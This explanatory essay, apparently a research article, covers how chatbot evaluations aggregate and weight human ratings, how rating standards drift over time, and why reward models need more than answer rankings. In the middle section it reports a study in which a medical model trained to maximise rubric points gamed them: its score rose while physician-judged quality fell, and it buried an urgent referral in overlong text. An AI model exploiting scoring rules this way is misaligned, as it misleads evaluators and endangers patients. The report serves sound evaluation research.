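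Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the stated chances don't measure how much better a system is. People considered curie better than babbage, davinci better than curie, and the human source about as good as davinci. Yet they gave babbage a 69% chance of being better than ada and the human source only a 58% chance of being better than ada. Averaging chances can also hide disagreement. If one person gives X a 90% chance of being better than Y and two give it 40%, the average is 57%, which favours X although two of the three people lean towards Y.

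### Putting raters on one scale

One might hope that differences between raters would cancel out in a large enough sample. Suppose raters do share a true scale, but each reports a gap of d between two systems as a times d. The average reported gap is then

(mean of a) × (mean of d) + covariance of a and d.

If how widely people spread their scores is unrelated to which system they prefer, the covariance is zero and the average has the right sign. But if the people who prefer Y tend to use a narrower range, X can win no matter how many people take part. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, makes a similar point about happiness surveys, where random differences may cancel out but differences between cultures could be systematic.

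Evaluators often try to remove such differences by standardising each rater's scores, which means subtracting the rater's mean from each score and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. The result stays the same if we replace u with 3u − 10, so standardising solves the arithmetical problem in the opening example. But with only two chatbots to rate, each rater's preferred one gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the original gap. X and Y then tie, because the standardised scores, like votes, record only which chatbot each rater prefers.

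With more than two chatbots, the standardised comparison between any two also depends on the scores of the others. Suppose our two raters also score a chatbot Z. If the first gives Z a 1 and the second gives it a 6, Y beats X by 1.22 standardised points. If they instead give Z a 7 and a 1, X beats Y by 1.65, even though their scores for X and Y haven't changed. This dependence violates the fourth condition of Arrow's theorem, which is why the theorem doesn't rule out standardising.

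Standardising each rater's scores can also erase real differences. A rater who saw only excellent answers and one who saw only poor answers end up with the same mean. If a rater considers all the answers nearly equal, standardising enlarges their small differences, along with any random errors. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that it also can't correct uneven steps within one person's scale.

Reference answers that every rater scores give evaluators direct evidence about how raters' scales compare. Suppose the first rater gives two reference answers 2 and 8, while the second gives them 4 and 6. The linear formula 3u − 10 converts the second rater's scores to the first's, and it is the same conversion that made Y win in the opening example. A single reference answer can't determine both the unit and the zero point. The severity correction in the many-facet Rasch model can't either, because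 it shifts each rater's scores but assumes that all raters share a unit.

The conversion assumes that both raters see the same difference in value between the reference answers. If the answers differ mainly in style, and the second rater cares little about style, a gap of 2 may accurately reflect a small difference in value to that rater. The conversion would then wrongly triple the weight of that rater's opinions about everything else. Evaluators can check this by adding reference answers that differ in accuracy, tone and other qualities. If no straight line relates the two raters' scores across these answers, the raters probably disagree about values or use uneven steps, and changing the unit and zero point won't fix either problem.

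Plant argues that raters look for the most obvious reading of a scale. If so, they may already have shared reference points, because they might take the ends of the scale as the highest and lowest values that occur in practice. Shared reference points seem less likely for chatbot answers than for happiness, because raters who have used the latest systems will have a different idea of the best answer that occurs in practice from those who haven't.

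The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgement, a voting method that avoids adding scores. Voters give each candidate a grade in words, such as "excellent", "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. To break a tie, officials remove one median grade at a time from each tied candidate until their medians differ.

The method requires everyone to mean the same thing by each grade, but the steps between grades need not be equal. It also limits the effect of exaggeration, because a voter who already grades a candidate above the median can't raise the median by giving a higher grade.

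But medians ignore a lot of information. Suppose three people give X grades of 4, 1 and 3, and Y grades of 5, 2 and 2, in the same order. X has the higher median, 3 against 2, although two of the three people prefer Y and Y has the higher mean. A system can also lead in every part of an evaluation and still lose overall:

| | Grades for X | Grades for Y | Median for X | Median for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
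| English raters | 2, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| French raters | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| All raters | 1, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |

This can't happen with means when the same people rate both systems. Medians are also a poor guide to safety, because an answer's median grade can still be "good" when three of seven raters consider it dangerous.

### Points for different qualities

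Evaluators also add up scores for different qualities and tasks, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical chatbots. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the most it could have earned. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the criteria cover matters as different as factual accuracy, referring patients to urgent care and following instructions. Adding their points sets how much of one makes up for a lack of another. If urgent referral is worth 10 points and a clear explanation is worth 5, two clear explanations make up for one missed referral.

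How much a criterion counts toward the overall score also depends on how many other criteria the conversation has. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each conversation counts equally in the overall score, however many criteria it has. A referral worth 10 points is therefore half of a conversation's score if 20 points are available, but a tenth if 100 are.

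*MoveBench* (2026), a test of sports and health coaching, instead pools the points for all its open-ended questions, so questions with more points count more. Pooling can change which system wins. Suppose one system earns 20 of 20 points on a short list of criteria and 40 of 100 on a long one, while another earns 10 and 80. The first wins 70% to 65% if both lists count equally, but the second wins 75% to 50% if we pool the points.

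*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) defines its points in words. Experts wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions about law and finance, with weights from −10 to 10. Criteria worth 8 to 10 points are essential, and an answer that misses one fails to address the question adequately. Those worth 1 to 3 are optional extras that don't affect whether the answer is basically correct. Yet three 3-point extras outweigh an essential criterion worth 8, and four outweigh a −10, which marks an error so severe that it makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical. Independent experts who checked the criteria agreed that 93.9% were valid, but this doesn't show that they would have accepted these trade-offs.

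A system can exploit such trades if its developer trains it to maximise the total. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured some of them before any such training, by editing a small model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, similar to the shift of about 1 point from rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

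The researchers then trained the model to maximise its points. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in a long text.

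Another version grouped related criteria and awarded a group's points only if an answer met all of its criteria. Each group also had a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled its points. Training on these groups raised the two scores to 35.0 and 36.8, but the second was still well below the untrained model's. Another AI system graded all these answers, and clinicians might have judged them differently. Adding points doesn't always do such harm. In writing tasks, judges who saw no criteria strongly preferred the model trained on ordinary sums.

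Better weights might reduce bad trades. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example of equal weights letting a wrong answer about the capital of France beat the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They asked a language model which criterion in each pair was more important and calculated weights from its answers. On six tests, using these weights identified the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than using equal weights did. Asking the model for numerical weights directly helped less and made results worse on two tests.

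Yang and colleagues turn these comparisons into weights by treating the more important criterion in each pair as a fixed number of times as important as the other. They choose this number separately for each test. Any value from 2 upwards gave similar accuracy, so accuracy seems to have depended mostly on the order of importance. An answer's total score would still depend on the number chosen. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) finds no consistent improvement from changing the weights and concludes that the design of the criteria matters more.

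As with the two raters, giving criteria equal weights doesn't give them equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM judge whose score for each criterion reflects its confidence that an answer meets it. If answers that meet a criterion score Δ higher on average than answers that don't, a criterion with weight w has an effective weight of wΔ. With equal weights, a judge that is more confident about spelling than about tact gives spelling more influence.

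Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by rescaling the scores to make Δ the same for every criterion. The share of answer sets that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This is partly because dividing by a small Δ magnifies the errors in that criterion's scores, just as standardising can magnify a rater's errors. They defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer meets, so the test assumes that all criteria are equally valuable.

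Some changes to the exchange rates alter systems' scores but not their order. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' conversations. Some of its criteria give full points for doing at least one of several things, and others only for doing all of them. They split each of these into separate criteria, divided the points equally among them, and graded the same answers again. The scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but their ranking stayed the same under both judges. An evaluator could trust the ranking here without knowing which way of awarding points was right, but a company that required a minimum score might approve a model under one version and reject it under the other.

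Some evaluators don't let points for other qualities make up for certain failures. In *MoveBench*, three judges vote separately on safety criteria, and their verdict can override the other points. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives medical safety 1.25 times the weight of most other qualities, each graded from 0 to 2. If the weighted scores were only added up, 2.5 extra points elsewhere would make up for a fall from 2 to 0 in safety, so the researchers also record critical failures separately.

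A safety override gives one criterion the power of Arrow's dictator. Giving one person that power would be unfair because it ignores everyone else's interests, but a company can reasonably let one criterion decide. However, safety problems vary in severity. If a slightly excessive warning and a fatal dose both trigger the override, the evaluation treats them as equally bad. If only serious problems trigger it, someone has to decide how serious they must be, and better style and clarity can still offset smaller problems at whatever rate the points imply.

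## Do ratings mean the same thing months later?

Suppose a company's reviewers give its chatbot an average of 4.2 out of 5 in March and 3.9 in September. The chatbot may have become worse, but the average could also have fallen for other reasons.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The item | An update made the answers worse | Mix saved answers from both months and have the same people rate them |
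| A rater's standard | A reviewer has used better chatbots since March and now expects more | Have the reviewer rate an unchanged answer again |
| The mix of raters | A stricter reviewer joined in June | Compare reviewers on the same answers |
| The scale's conventional meaning | Reviewers now keep 5 for outstanding answers, though ordinary ones please them as much as before | Compare the grades with what reviewers write or say in private |

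Drift is a change over time in the score given to an unchanged item, so only the last three causes produce it. The item can change even if the chatbot stays the same, because users may start asking harder questions and get worse answers.

### Adaptation-level theory

The psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory offers a reason for standards to move. It holds that people judge each thing against a reference level set by their past experience. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, which applies the theory to satisfaction with pay, gives the formula

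J = k(S − S̄).

J is the judgement, S is the size or quality of the thing being judged, and S̄ is the adaptation level. The constant k fits judgements to the range of possible answers. In the simplest version, S̄ is the average of everything the person has experienced. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* gives a fuller version, in which S̄ is a weighted geometric mean and the weights depend on how recent each experience was.

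Suppose a reviewer's rating is 3 + J, with k = 0.05. If the answers the reviewer has seen have an average quality of 60, an answer with a quality of 60 gets a 3. If chatbots improve over the next year and the average rises to 80, the same answer gets a 2. If the reviewer's adaptation level always equaled the average quality of the chatbots' current answers, the reviewer's average rating would stay at 3 however much the chatbots improved.

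This kind of drift should not affect comparisons. Answers worth 60 and 70 get 3.0 and 3.5 in the first year and 2.0 and 2.5 in the second, so their order and the gap between them stay the same. In range-frequency theory, the gap can change with the spread of the other answers, but *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* points out that spread makes no difference in Helson's theory.

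### A million votes on unchanged chatbots

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) investigated whether the users had changed instead. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and see answers from two models. Visitors can vote for either answer, call a tie or choose "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting.

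Chen and colleagues kept only votes on pairs of models that should not have changed, either because they were dated versions that developers promise not to alter or because they were open models with published weights. They used the remaining 1,260,967 votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, to estimate how verdicts on the same pair changed over time.

| | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
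|---|---|---|
| Votes for "both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| Votes for one answer | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Ties | −0.09 points (not significant) | +0.05 points (not significant) |
| Stronger model's share of votes for one answer | +0.13 points (not significant) | 0.00 points |

A rise of 1.71 percentage points a month is large, since "both are bad" received 17.1% of votes over the whole period. Its share rose for all fourteen model pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% across them combined. Yet in 2024, voters who picked an answer chose the stronger model's as often at the end as at the start.

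The models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 has an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. This is roughly what adaptation-level theory predicts if people's expectations rise as fast as the models improve.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations and found that harder prompts explain little of the rise. It was still 1.57 points a month after they accounted for conversation length and the language, content and difficulty of prompts, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts. It was 1.16 points even for models whose answers had kept a stable length, which suggests that the rise isn't just due to developers quietly changing how they ran supposedly fixed models. The rise also continued between changes to the website.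 These checks are thorough, but the data contain no text, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical prompts.

A changing mix of voters doesn't explain the rise either. Among voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month when the researchers compared each voter's own votes over time. The rise was 2.30 points when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair, though this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers' standards rose too, with each month's new voters 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers in their first recorded vote.

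"The same voter" here means the same network address. Several people in an office can share an address, and one person can use several. If an office's sceptics found the site after its enthusiasts, their shared address would look like a single voter becoming harsher. The change in newcomers' ratings is harder to explain this way, but later newcomers may have been different kinds of people from earlier ones.

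The evidence that comparisons are stable is weaker for 2023. Among votes that favored one answer, the stronger model's share fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its starting level. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The trend for the whole period doesn't show this fall because 92% of the votes date from 2024. Few people voted in the early months, and only on a small set of models, so we can't tell whether people's comparisons changed or the early figures were unusual.

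Even the flat share in 2024 doesn't prove that every comparison stayed the same. More votes went to "both are bad". If voters who were unsure which answer was better had been especially likely to reject both, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes would have risen without any change in how people compared answers. Opposite changes in different pairs could also cancel out.

We can't tell from the votes how a numeric rating would have changed. A vote of "both are bad" means that even the better answer fell below the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer. If the quality of the better answer is normally distributed, raising that threshold by 0.29 standard deviations would produce the rise from 15.5% to 23.3%. But a five-point scale has four thresholds, and the votes are evidence about only one. If only the lowest threshold had risen, there would be more ones and fewer twos but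 the same number of fives, whereas if all four had risen, every grade would mean something different.

It is also unclear why the voters became harsher. They may have required higher quality, or read more closely and noticed more faults. Better AI may be the cause, but the average strength of the models rose almost in a straight line with time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, so if experience with better models raised their standards, it did so gradually.

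### A stricter reviewer and a hidden improvement

A change of raters can also hide progress. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches, and scored them on nine qualities such as delays, audio and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A worked on every batch and scored alone until late May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch.

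B's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's on the same batches, so the raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After the researchers adjusted for who had scored each interview, the average rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month, and the total improvement from March to August was 0.53 standard deviations.

In this study, an average score has a simple structure:

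average score = agent's quality + Σ (reviewer's share of the scores × reviewer's severity) + noise.

A reviewer's severity is how much their ratings usually differ from A's, so A's severity is 0 and B's is −0.79 standard deviations. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 interviews, or 43%. B's share alone lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations compared with early May, when A scored every interview. The agent had improved by 0.48 since then, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13.

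Researchers can make this correction only if reviewers overlap. When A and B score interviews from the same batch, they are rating the same agent, so the difference between their average scores measures the difference in their severity. A's scores in earlier and later batches then show how the agent changed. If A had left on the day B arrived, researchers could not have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent. The method also assumes that neither reviewer systematically gets the harder interviews.

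One number per reviewer was not enough to correct for differences in harshness. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A about delays but only 0.13 harsher about the structure of the conversation, and B flagged critical failures less often than A. The overall gap between them also varied between 0.53 and 0.90 across batches, so the correction is more trustworthy for a trend over several months than for any single batch.

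Comparing reviewers whose work overlaps can show how their standards differ, but not whether their standards all shifted in the same direction. If A and B both became pickier, as Arena's voters did, the agent improved by more than 0.53 standard deviations, and if both became more lenient, it improved by less. Zhang and Esposito didn't have reviewers repeatedly score the same recordings, so they had to assume that standards stayed the same. They also found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is evidence from outside the ratings that the agent improved.

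They also recommend treating each new version of an LLM judge as a new rater. A judge whose weights stay fixed can't become stricter between March and September, but when a company replaces it, the old and new versions need to score some of the same answers. A developer can also change the model without changing its name, so the same name doesn't guarantee the same judge.

### Why marketplace ratings rise

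Ratings drift upwards on many websites. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. In one, a market for freelance work, the share of workers receiving a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Public scores may have risen because the work improved, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other records of what employers thought. For nine months, employers gave both a public score and a private one that the platform promised not to show to workers or other employers. Over that period, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars in public.

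The researchers also trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. Average ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over ten years, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 from the text of the later reviews. On this estimate, 67.7% of the rise was inflation. Employers who called work "terrible", for example, gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Inflation's true share of the rise may be higher, because written praise can inflate too.

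Here the scale's conventional meaning changed. An employer can be just as unhappy with a job as before and still give it more stars, knowing that other people now read four stars as a complaint. Filippas and colleagues think the cause is that low ratings harm workers, and that some of this harm comes back to the employer as guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. In their model, an employer gives an honest bad rating only if

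b > c × Δw,

where b is the benefit of being honest, Δw is how much the rating costs the worker, and c is the share of that cost the employer feels.

As low ratings become rare, each one should hurt a worker more, which gives employers another reason not to give them. The formal model doesn't reproduce this escalation. In the model, ratings are either good or bad, and a good rating becomes worth less as employers give more undeserved ones. The penalty for a bad rating therefore shrinks, and inflation levels off.

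A change on the platform supports the idea that employers give higher scores when a low score could have unpleasant consequences. In 2015 the platform began publishing averages of the private scores, updating a worker's average only after five new scores so that the worker couldn't tell who had given which. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of written reviews changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation from workers who couldn't identify them, so many were probably reluctant to harm a worker's prospects.

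*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) analysed an experiment on the same platform that added a question to the feedback form. Some clients answered on a scale from 0 to 5, and others chose among phrases such as "Above Average" and "Best Freelancer I've Hired". On the numeric scale, 80.6% of answers were a 5, while the top answer received at most 35.8% on any of the scales with words.

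Clients applied the old convention to the new numeric question. When the platform introduced a numeric scale in 2007, ratings started at about 3.8 stars and took three months to reach 4.1. Average answers on the verbal scales showed no visible inflation in 90 days. However, Garg and Johari estimate that answers from clients who gave many ratings rose by about a full point after 100 ratings, so the averages may still inflate eventually.

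The difference between freelancers and chatbots helps explain why ratings can drift up or down. Arena's visitors judge anonymous software, so a harsh vote has no consequences for them or for anyone they have dealt with. Rising expectations can then make their judgments harsher, with little to offset the effect. Expectations may rise in a freelance market too, but clients are reluctant to give low ratings because of the consequences, and this pushes scores up. Ratings of AI could inflate in the same way if, for example, contractors had to explain every low score in writing.

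Adaptation can also raise scores. Reviewers who spend a month on a weak model after a month on a strong one should become more lenient. Ratings of an unchanged product can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Filippas and colleagues cite evidence from Amazon that a product's first buyers tend to value it more than later buyers do.

### Correcting drift with reference items

If raters score an unchanged reference item at both dates, evaluators can subtract its drift from the change they want to measure:

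corrected change = change in the item's score − change in the reference item's score.

Suppose a chatbot's average falls from 4.2 to 3.9, while the average for a set of saved answers falls from 3.6 to 3.2. The corrected change is −0.3 − (−0.4) = +0.1, so the chatbot probably improved slightly.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 unchanged models that had many votes over at least four months. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, so anyone tracking each model separately would have concluded that those 17 had got worse. For each model, they estimated each month's drift from pairs without that model and subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend, so the drift was mostly but not entirely shared.

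This is a good test because no model's own votes contributed to its correction. But the reference models answered new prompts each month, so if prompts had become harder for all models alike, the correction would have removed that effect too. Having voters rate the same saved prompts and answers each month would measure changes in the voters alone.

Reference items can also create false confidence. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each person rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper, with the published idea staying the same in both rounds. Between rounds, the team adjusted its AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to select the AI-generated ideas for the second round.

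The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the idea that was the same in both rounds gained 0.44 points. Subtracting each person's change on that idea turned the AI ideas' gain into a loss of 0.16 points. The researchers concluded that tuning the system to one round of ratings had produced no lasting improvement.

The evidence for drift is weak, however. The 95% interval for the unchanged idea's gain runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the gain could be due to chance. Because individual scores were noisy and each person had only one reference item, the average correction was uncertain by almost 0.6 points either way, twice the gain the team wanted to check. The corrected result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45.

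Other figures in the study also count against a general rise in leniency. On average, 2.8 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. The AI ideas that appeared only in the second round scored 0.57 points higher than those that appeared only in the first, which is enough to explain nearly all of the overall 0.29-point gain. By a rough calculation, scores for the repeated AI ideas hardly changed. These ideas were also unchanged between rounds, so using them as references would have left most of the gain in place. Perhaps people liked the published ideas more on a second reading, or perhaps the 0.44-point rise in those ideas' scores was noise.

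Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, and found no significant change between rounds. People's priorities can apparently stay the same while their scores shift overall, though three weeks is a short time for priorities to change.

The correction assumes that ratings of the reference items drift as much as ratings of the items under test. That can fail if raters become stricter about factual errors but not about style, and the references contain few factual errors. It can also fail if raters remember a reference item and repeat their old score, which would hide a change in their standard. Every job in the freelance market was different, so Filippas and colleagues had no unchanged item to use as a reference and had to rely on private scores and written reviews.

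Reference items at the ends of the scale can hide changes in standards. If everyone already gives an old answer a 1, its score can't fall when standards rise. This will happen to most references as AI improves, so evaluators have to replace them. Raters should score the old and new references together for a while to keep scores comparable over time, just as reviewers need to overlap.

Subtracting the same number of percentage points from every model's rejection rate can also mislead. Suppose the threshold for an acceptable answer rises by 0.29 standard deviations. If quality is normally distributed, a 15.5% rejection rate will rise by 7.8 points, but a 2% rate will rise by only about 2. Subtracting 7.8 points from both would make the system with the lower rate appear to have improved when it hadn't changed. On Arena, the monthly rise was similar for weak, middling and strong pairs, so this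 problem was small there.

### Error or a real change in values?

A correction keeps the earlier standard, but sometimes the later one is the one that matters. In 2023, someone might have accepted chatbot code that took an hour to fix, because writing it themselves would have taken three. Once another chatbot can produce code that needs no fixing, using the old code wastes an hour, so the user has good reason to value it less even though it hasn't changed.

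A company should remove this kind of drift when it wants to know whether an update damaged its chatbot, but keep it when it wants to know whether its customers are satisfied. Chen and colleagues recommend that evaluation platforms report measures against both a fixed standard and a current one.

By contrast, the scale's conventional meaning can change without any change in values. The average rating for "terrible" work rose from 1.4 stars to 2.4, but employers didn't start to value terrible work more. A company would learn nothing about satisfaction by keeping that drift in its ratings, and anyone who compared the two averages would draw the wrong conclusion.

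Ratings can also change because raters read more closely. Suppose raters gave a piece of medical advice a 5 in March because they missed a dangerous dose, and a 2 in September because they noticed it. They may have wanted the same thing from the advice both times. The March score was a mistake, and adjusting September's scores to match the March standard would bring the mistake back.

Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to tell whether raters are reading more closely or have raised their standards. If raters find more of the flaws than before, they are reading more closely. If they find the same flaws but reject more answers because of them, they have raised their standards.

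## Does training an AI need cardinal reward, and can rankings supply it?

Developers use human judgements to train chatbots as well as test them. Training raises a chatbot's average score from a reward model, which learns mostly from comparisons of answers. If training depends on how much better one answer is than another, that information has to come from something other than the raters' choices.

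### Why training depends on differences

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A chatbot is a policy whose actions are its answers. If π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y),

summed over all prompts and answers. The probabilities for each prompt add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. The sum then changes in proportion to the difference between their rewards.

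The order of the answers would be enough if training could improve each prompt separately, because the developer could make the best answer to every prompt certain. But one network produces all the answers, and an update that helps with one prompt can hurt another. Suppose a safe answer to a medical question is worth 100 more than a dangerous one, and a stylish answer to a history question is worth 0.2 more than a plain one. An update raises the chance of the safe answer by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of the stylish answer by 50. The expected reward changes by

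0.05 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.2 = +4.9.

If every better answer instead counts for 1 more than the worse one, the change is 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45, and training would not make the update.

Differences can matter even for a single decision if its outcome is uncertain, as with the editor's gambles. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic.

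### Which changes to a reward function are harmless?

Many different reward functions lead to the same choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state the exact condition for an agent that moves from state to state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. Two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

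- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), then pays the agent γΦ(s′) for arriving in state s′ and charges it Φ(s) for leaving s.
- Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same.

Potential shaping does not change how policies rank because the added rewards cancel. An agent that goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ receives an extra γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) for the first step and, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) for the second. The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) is left in the long run, so the returns of all policies that start in the same state shift by the same amount.

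Redistributing reward between outcomes is harmless only while their chances stay the same. If a search succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to a reward of 5 either way. But if the search succeeds 90% of the time in another setting, the first scheme gives 9 on average and the second still gives 5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the training data don't rule out this redistribution, the learned average reward can take any value for actions whose chances have changed.

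Relabelling ordinal grades can stretch one part of the scale and not another, but none of the three changes lets a developer do this to rewards. When chance affects the outcome, even perfectly accurate comparisons therefore don't provide enough information, because they reveal only an order. Preferences between gambles on whole courses of action do provide enough, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem suggests.

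Skalse and colleagues also find that comparisons with errors can reveal more than comparisons without them, because how often mistakes occur shows how close two options are. Michell saw the same paradox in Rasch's model of mental tests. The result depends heavily on the errors following the assumed formula exactly.

### From choice frequencies to score differences

That formula is usually the Bradley–Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions that lead to it:

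1. Each answer to a prompt has a fixed value, r.
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias, b, to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total.
3. Across annotators, the difference between the biases for two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. This is a bell-shaped curve with a share of 1/(1 + e^(−t)) below any point t.

An annotator picks answer 1 if r₁ + b₁ is greater than r₂ + b₂, which means that b₂ − b₁ is less than r₁ − r₂. By the third assumption, the share of annotators who do so is

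P = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), and so r₁ − r₂ = log(P/(1 − P)).

If 73% of annotators prefer the first answer, its score is 1 higher. If 99% do, it is 4.6 higher.

The size of these differences depends on the assumed curve. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's model instead assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution. Under that model, a 99% majority implies a difference 3.4 times as large as a 75% majority does, compared with 4.2 times under Bradley–Terry. Both models put the answers in the same order, but they can lead to different trade-offs.

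A more serious problem is that the model assumes the same spread of biases for every pair of answers. If the spread is s times the standard one, the formula gives (r₁ − r₂)/s instead of r₁ − r₂. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two improvements that almost everyone would choose, one correcting an obvious spelling mistake and the other replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. If the spelling fix is worth 0.2, with s at 0.04, and the medical fix is worth 100, with s at 20, both get a score difference of 5 and win 99.3% of votes, although the medical fix is worth 500 times as much.

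Reward models rarely have such frequencies to learn from. Chatbot Arena collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, but a typical training dataset compares each answer with only one other. A single vote doesn't show how many people would agree with it, so the reward model has to generalise from votes on similar answers. Its score differences therefore also depend on which answers it treats as similar.

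### Two developers with the same rankings

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose models A and B differ on only two prompts. A gives the better medical answer, and B gives the better history answer. One developer cares more about medicine and prefers A, while another cares more about history and prefers B. They agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so they give identical comparisons. The algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

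More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, even if they contained no mistakes, but other kinds of ranking would. The developers could say which whole model they prefer, as people did in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's test of GPT-3, or which of the two improvements matters more. The proof therefore shows that rankings of answers are not enough, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of ranking or show how often the missing information would change the result.

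Training seems to involve trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's fit to people's choices improved on average but got worse on 27% of the prompts. Some of those examples may have had faulty labels, in which case a worse fit would not be a problem.

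A second theorem gives the exact freedom in a chatbot's reward. Two reward functions, r and r′, put all models in the same order if and only if

r′(x, y) = a r(x, y) + b(x),

where a is positive and the same for every prompt, while b can differ between prompts. In other words, all prompts must share a unit, but each can have its own zero. The zero doesn't matter because every model answers the same prompts, so adding 50 to every answer to one prompt gives all models the same bonus. This is potential shaping for an agent that acts only once, with the prompt as its starting state.

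The unit matters because a rater who spreads scores twice as widely for poems as for tax questions doubles the weight of poems in training.

Whitfill and Slocum object to using ratings from 1 to 5 as rewards because a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. But training doesn't need meaningful ratios between ratings, because adding the same constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change what the model learns. Using the ratings as rewards does assume that going from 4 to 5 on a poem is worth as much as going from 1 to 2 on a medical answer, which is hardly more plausible.

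### Paying for a better answer

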